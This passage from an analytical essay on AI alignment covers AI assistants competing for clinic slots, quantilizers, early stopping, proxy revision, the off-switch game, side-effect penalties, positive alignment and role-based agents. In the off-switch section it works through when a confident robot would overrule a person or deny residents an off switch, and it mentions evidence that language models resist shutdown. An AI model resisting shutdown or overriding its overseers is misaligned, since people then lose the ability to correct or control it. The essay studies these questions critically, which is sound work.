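This makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI-assisted policing and competition between countries could defeat it. They also explain that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income can backfire, because it protects people from poverty but makes them dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

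People might also lose influence while living comfortably. If they felt just as good as before, a hedonist would see no loss of well-being, but anyone who thinks freedom is part of well-being would see a large one.

### A wiser AI or better institutions

One possible remedy is to train every AI to understand collective well-being and act on that understanding. Laws cover only harms that somebody has noticed, and Willis and colleagues point out that assistants act too quickly and too often for users to approve each decision. An assistant that cared about other patients could stop hoarding appointments before anyone wrote a rule against it.

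But its user would end at −9, and she could switch to a less considerate assistant. Tewolde and colleagues similarly object that training models to be more public-spirited works only if developers and users choose to do it. Putting a single benevolent AI in charge of everything would remove the competition, but Korinek and Balwit warn that even a perfect altruist becomes a dictator if it is wrong about what society wants and no democratic process can correct it.

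Institutions can work without goodwill. Contracts and mediators produced cooperation among models that were instructed to be selfish, and the clinic's limit on reservations requires no theory of the good life. Institutions are therefore the better remedy for conflicts like the one at the clinic, because they change each assistant's incentives.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that their arrangements make cooperation possible among rational players, but everyone acting selfishly is also a stable outcome. The arrangements still need someone to enforce them, and gradual disempowerment would weaken the governments and courts that do so. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI as mostly temporary, since companies will look for ways around them and countries that adopt them may fall behind.

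Cooperation among the assistants could even make things worse for other people. Suppose an eleventh patient has no assistant and books by phone. The ten assistants could sign a contract to divide all the best slots among their users, who would all be better off. The eleventh patient would have no say in the contract, so she would need somebody else, such as the clinic or a regulator, to notice that she could no longer get an appointment.

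## Acting well without a complete specification

The clinic could limit every assistant to one slot without knowing what makes a patient's life go well. Researchers have looked for ways to make a single powerful system similarly safe when its goal leaves something out.

### Searching less hard

The city's system closes every street because it looks for the plan with the fewest recorded deaths. A *quantilizer* ranks plans the same way, but picks one at random from the best-scoring share of plans that people might ordinarily choose. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the design, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it.

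Suppose the city collects a very large pool of plans typical of those traffic engineers propose, and one in a million closes every street. A maximiser would find such a plan and carry it out. A quantilizer set at 1% discards the worst-scoring 99% of the pool and picks at random from the rest. Each remaining plan is 100 times as likely to be picked as before, so the chance of picking one that closes every street is one in 10,000.

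The same arithmetic limits harm in general. If the system keeps the best fraction *q* of the pool, no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was, so expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what it would be if the system picked from the whole pool at random. When *q* is 100%, the system imitates the engineers, and as *q* shrinks it behaves more like a maximiser.

*Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains a single rotten one. A random pick is very likely to be safe, but only because most of the heap is good. A quantilizer therefore protects people from bizarre plans, but not from harm that planners ordinarily do, such as cutting a little-used bus route. If engineers cut the woman's route in 5% of their plans, and the savings pay for safer junctions, every plan in the best 1% could include the cut. The limit on the probability of the cut is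 100 times 5%, or 500%, which rules out nothing.

The protection also weakens when a system makes many decisions. Suppose a disaster requires three steps in a row, and engineers take each step one time in a hundred, so they would cause the disaster once in a million attempts. A 1% quantilizer that chooses each step separately would take all three every time if each harmful step had the best score. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

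The guarantee also depends on how the proxy is wrong. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that it holds only if there is a limit on how much better a plan can be than its score suggests. Suppose the score misses 100 points of good from each of 99% of the engineers' plans, and 9,900 points of harm from each of the other 1%. These hidden effects cancel out on average, so the pool looks harmless. But if the harmful plans have the best scores, a 1% quantilizer picks only harmful plans.

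Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple computer games with flawed scores. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score rewarded it for leaning forward, so a system trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers trained on recordings of human play beat the maximisers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, one quantilizer did much better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including a pinball game that was the only one to meet the conditions for the guarantee.

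To build a quantilizer for a city or a country, engineers would first need a pool of ordinary plans that they could trust. In a reply to a reader on Forethought's newsletter, a writer who favours a different kind of cautious AI says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Best-of-*n* sampling with language models comes close to quantilizing, because picking the best of 100 answers makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as before. However, the pool is then whatever the language model tends to write, and Gao and colleagues found that too much selection could still make answers worse.

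### Stopping in time

Another option is to let the system maximise its proxy but switch it off before the damage starts. The website's designers would have had the best possible site if they had stopped it when all four attributes reached 5.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied how often stopping optimisation early would help. They trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching paths, using proxies that differed from the true goal by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, results on the true goal got worse once optimisation passed some point. In most of the others, more optimisation kept helping, so stopping early would have led to worse results.

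Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. To apply such a rule to a society, somebody would need to estimate how wrong the proxy could be. If the city's estimate is too low, the system runs too long, and if it is too high, the system stops while residents are still gaining.

Neth discusses "chill optimization", a method that relies on people's judgement instead. People build the best proxy they can and let the system optimise it. If things start getting worse, they stop the system, improve the proxy and try again. They only need to know whether life is getting better or worse, not by how much. Neth considers this a plausible approach to public policy, though it doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even any improvement.

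Noticing that things are getting worse is harder than it sounds. If the system closes a street every month and the harm takes six months to show up in surveys, it will have closed six more streets by then. A new employer might also raise residents' satisfaction by as much as the closures lower it, so the average doesn't change. Even if an organisation notices a decline, it may carry on anyway, as Facebook did with MSI.

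### Revising the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy as the world changes. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility people gain when a little more of the shared budget goes to it. In their website example, where the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). Extra budget therefore adds the most utility when it goes to the attribute the site has least of.

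When revenue and engagement are at 2 and diversity and community well-being are at 6, the first two each have a sensitivity of 0.25 and the other two about 0.08. A proxy made up of revenue and engagement is then a good choice. Once revenue and engagement have reached 6 and the other two have fallen to 3.7, diversity and well-being have the higher sensitivity, so the designers should switch to a proxy based on them.

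Switching isn't enough if the system is wasteful. In the worst case, the system destroys much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the designers can avoid a loss only by turning it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system reduces an omitted attribute only as much as it must to raise the proxy, and that it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Under these conditions, a proxy containing the most sensitive attributes raises true utility for a while.

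They prove a stronger result for a system that also keeps every omitted attribute constant. If the designers always choose the most and the least sensitive attributes as the proxy, the site eventually reaches its best possible state. Suppose the system finishes each trade before the designers choose the next pair:

| Proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Community well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
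| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Revenue + diversity | 5.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 6 | 18.95 |
| Engagement + well-being | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 19.90 |
| Revenue + engagement | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 19.95 |
| Diversity + well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

No proxy in the table covers more than two attributes, but the site does as well as if the system had maximised all four. Neth objects that to choose the pairs, the designers need to measure all four attributes and know how much people care about each. If they could measure community well-being, they could have included it from the start. Neth also doubts that a system can hold an attribute constant if nobody can measure it.

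I have found no way to defend the guarantee against this objection, but a rougher version of the method can work without a guarantee.

A council that cannot measure loneliness can still learn from residents that buses now matter more to them than another safe junction. Neth accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent failure. Judging a system by several proxies at once can also help, but it doesn't protect anything that all of them miss.

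### Staying uncertain

Stuart Russell proposes that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences while remaining unsure what those preferences are. It would learn about them from what people do, and it would have a reason to ask before acting, because an objection is evidence that its plan is bad. (Eckersley also wanted AI systems to keep some uncertainty about their objectives, because of the paradoxes of population ethics.)

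*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a simple model. A robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or show the plan to a person who can switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for that person, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10 to her, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot is 60% confident that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If it shows her the plan and she always decides correctly, she allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The last column of the table shows what happens if she chooses wrongly 10% of the time.

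| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Defer to someone who never errs | Defer to someone who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

A robot that is unsure whether its plan is good never does worse by deferring to a person who always decides correctly. If the person makes mistakes, deferring is better only if their error rate is lower than the chance that the plan is bad. A robot that is 95% sure its plan is good would therefore overrule a person who is wrong one time in ten.

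An AI system sometimes shouldn't let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a system that overestimates its own judgement, or underestimates other people's, could deny a city's residents an off switch for the same reason.

The size of the possible harm also matters. If a bad plan is worth −1,000 instead of −10, acting at once is worth −0.1 even at 99% confidence, while deferring to the person who errs 10% of the time is worth about 7.9. A system that takes the possibility of disaster seriously therefore has a strong reason to ask, even when it is nearly certain that its plan is good.

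Later work confirms that uncertainty matters but is not enough. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people are not perfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use.

A system also becomes less uncertain as it learns, even if it learns the wrong thing, so uncertainty protects people least when the system is confidently wrong. If an assistant assumes that Dan makes only random mistakes, each packet of cigarettes he buys makes it more confident that he wants them. If he later tells it to stop ordering them, it may dismiss the request as one of his mistakes.

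The game also has only one person at the switch, while a city may have a million residents. If a councillor likes the street plan, she will let it go ahead, and the fifty people who lose their bus cannot stop it. Deferring to her keeps a person in control but does not make the plan fair.

Finally, the model assumes that engineers can build a system whose goal really is to serve people. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Neth still thinks getting AI systems to accept shutdown is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every situation.

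### Setting limits

Designers can also protect particular things by setting minimum levels for them and letting no gain elsewhere make up for a shortfall. If the website's system still maximises revenue and engagement but must keep diversity and community well-being at or above a minimum, it will leave both exactly at that minimum.

| Minimum for diversity and for community well-being | Final utility |
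|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 16 |

Even a low minimum prevents much of the damage, but a minimum of 7 leaves so little room for revenue and engagement that people miss out on 4 points of utility. Neth's objection applies too, because the designers still have to measure what they protect, although they only need to know whether an attribute has fallen below its minimum.

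Rights can protect individuals in a similar way. Under a rule that no resident may lose more than one point of well-being, the city couldn't cut the bus without replacing it, for example with the minibus. If it couldn't provide a replacement, it would have to give up the street plan's £11.7 million net benefit. The rule would require the minibus even if it cost £2 million, whereas adding up well-being would not, because the fifty people's losses are valued at £1.3 million.

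Absolute rights are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the city forbids any plan that might cause a resident's death. Almost every change to the roads has some chance of fatally delaying an ambulance, so the rule would block even a redesign that would save nine lives a year. The city could allow very small risks instead, but then somebody has to decide how small, and whether a larger benefit justifies a larger risk.

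Minimum levels and rights protect only what somebody has thought to list. A penalty for side effects could cover the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a 2017 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to penalise an AI system for making the world very different from how it would have been without the system.

Suppose the redesign saves nine lives and disrupts the routines of 2,000 people, while closing every street saves ten lives and disrupts a million. The system scores one point per life saved and loses a fixed penalty for each person disrupted:

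| Penalty per person | Score for the redesign | Score for closing every street | Score for doing nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 | Close every street |
| 0.001 | 7 | −990 | 0 | Redesign |
| 0.005 | −1 | −4,990 | 0 | Do nothing |

The penalty doesn't have to be precise here, since any value between about 0.000001 and 0.0045 leads the system to choose the redesign. But if it is too high, the system does nothing and nine people die. The example also assumes that the designers know which changes to count. A penalty on every change would count the nine survivors' future lives as side effects. The designers would have to say which changes are good in order to exempt them.

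Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that it will remain hard to keep a system from affecting a large, unknown set of attributes. Penalties on individual systems can also miss harm that builds up across many of them, as it did at the clinic.

### Aiming at flourishing

Limits prevent harm but don't specify what good a system should do. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that work on AI safety has focused too much on preventing harm. They want AI systems to actively support human and ecological flourishing while remaining safe and cooperative.

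They compare the field to psychology, which spent most of the twentieth century studying illness. Psychologists learned to diagnose and treat many disorders, but a test for depression doesn't show what makes a life good. Similarly, developers have taught language models to refuse most harmful requests, yet a model could refuse all of them and still not help a lonely person.

Laukkonen and colleagues also hope that positive aims would prevent some harms before they appear. Developers now tend to fix problems such as sycophancy one at a time, sometimes only after people have been hurt. A model trained to care about a user's long-term good might be less likely to flatter her. This hypothesis is reasonable, and the paper cites evidence in partial support of it that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms in people. But that doesn't show that training a language model would work the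 same way.

A system that promotes flourishing could be paternalistic, pushing everyone towards its developer's idea of a good life. Laukkonen and colleagues answer that users and communities should choose the goals. One person could choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, while another could choose one that holds her to her long-term plans. They also want many legitimate centres of oversight instead of a single company or government deciding for everyone. The institutions they discuss include public constitutions, audits and ways to settle disputes.

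This answers the charge of paternalism fairly well for an adult who makes an informed choice about her own life. It works less well if the system has already influenced what she wants, as it did with Bob and his conspiracy theories. Many people will never change their assistant's default settings, so in practice the company will choose for them. Separate centres of oversight can also disagree. If one neighbourhood wants its streets free of cars and the next wants a fast road through both, letting each choose its own goal doesn't settle where the cars will go.

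The proposal is also vague. Laukkonen and colleagues deliberately define flourishing broadly, leave much of the defining and testing of targets to future research, and don't claim to offer a full solution. A broad definition leaves room for different cultures but makes it hard to show that a model has failed to meet it. They warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise, yet list "maximizing human flourishing" among the methods that could help. If developers turned flourishing into a score and trained a model to raise it, they would face the same problems as with any other proxy.

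### Following a role

Another possibility is to give up maximising. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* objects that even quantilizers rely on a proxy utility function, and explores agent designs without one. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made a related argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They think an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

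People already work this way. A good doctor gets consent, keeps confidences and refuses to prescribe what would harm her patient, without calculating which action would maximise his well-being. A city's planning system could likewise have duties to keep emergency routes open, report deaths honestly and consult residents before it changes their transport. It would then reject both closing every street and misfiling deaths, although nobody had given it a formula for well-being.

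Roles also limit what a system's mistakes can affect. A planning system with no authority over schools or hospitals can't rearrange them to improve its traffic figures. It is also easier for inspectors to check whether the system held a consultation than whether it made people flourish.

But a system can follow every rule of its role and still do harm. Planners can often cut a bus route lawfully after a consultation that nobody attends. Existing standards can also reflect old injustices, and people wrote most of them for human workers, who act slowly and handle few cases at a time. An AI planner that could redraw every route overnight might need duties that human planners don't have.

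A role requires less of an AI system than *Positive Alignment* does. A planner that only does its duty may never think of the minibus, while one that aims at flourishing might look for it. The two approaches can work together if the role sets the limits and the people affected choose the goals within them. The woman would then have a right to be consulted before the city cut her bus, and the system would have a reason to look for another way to get her to her sister's house.
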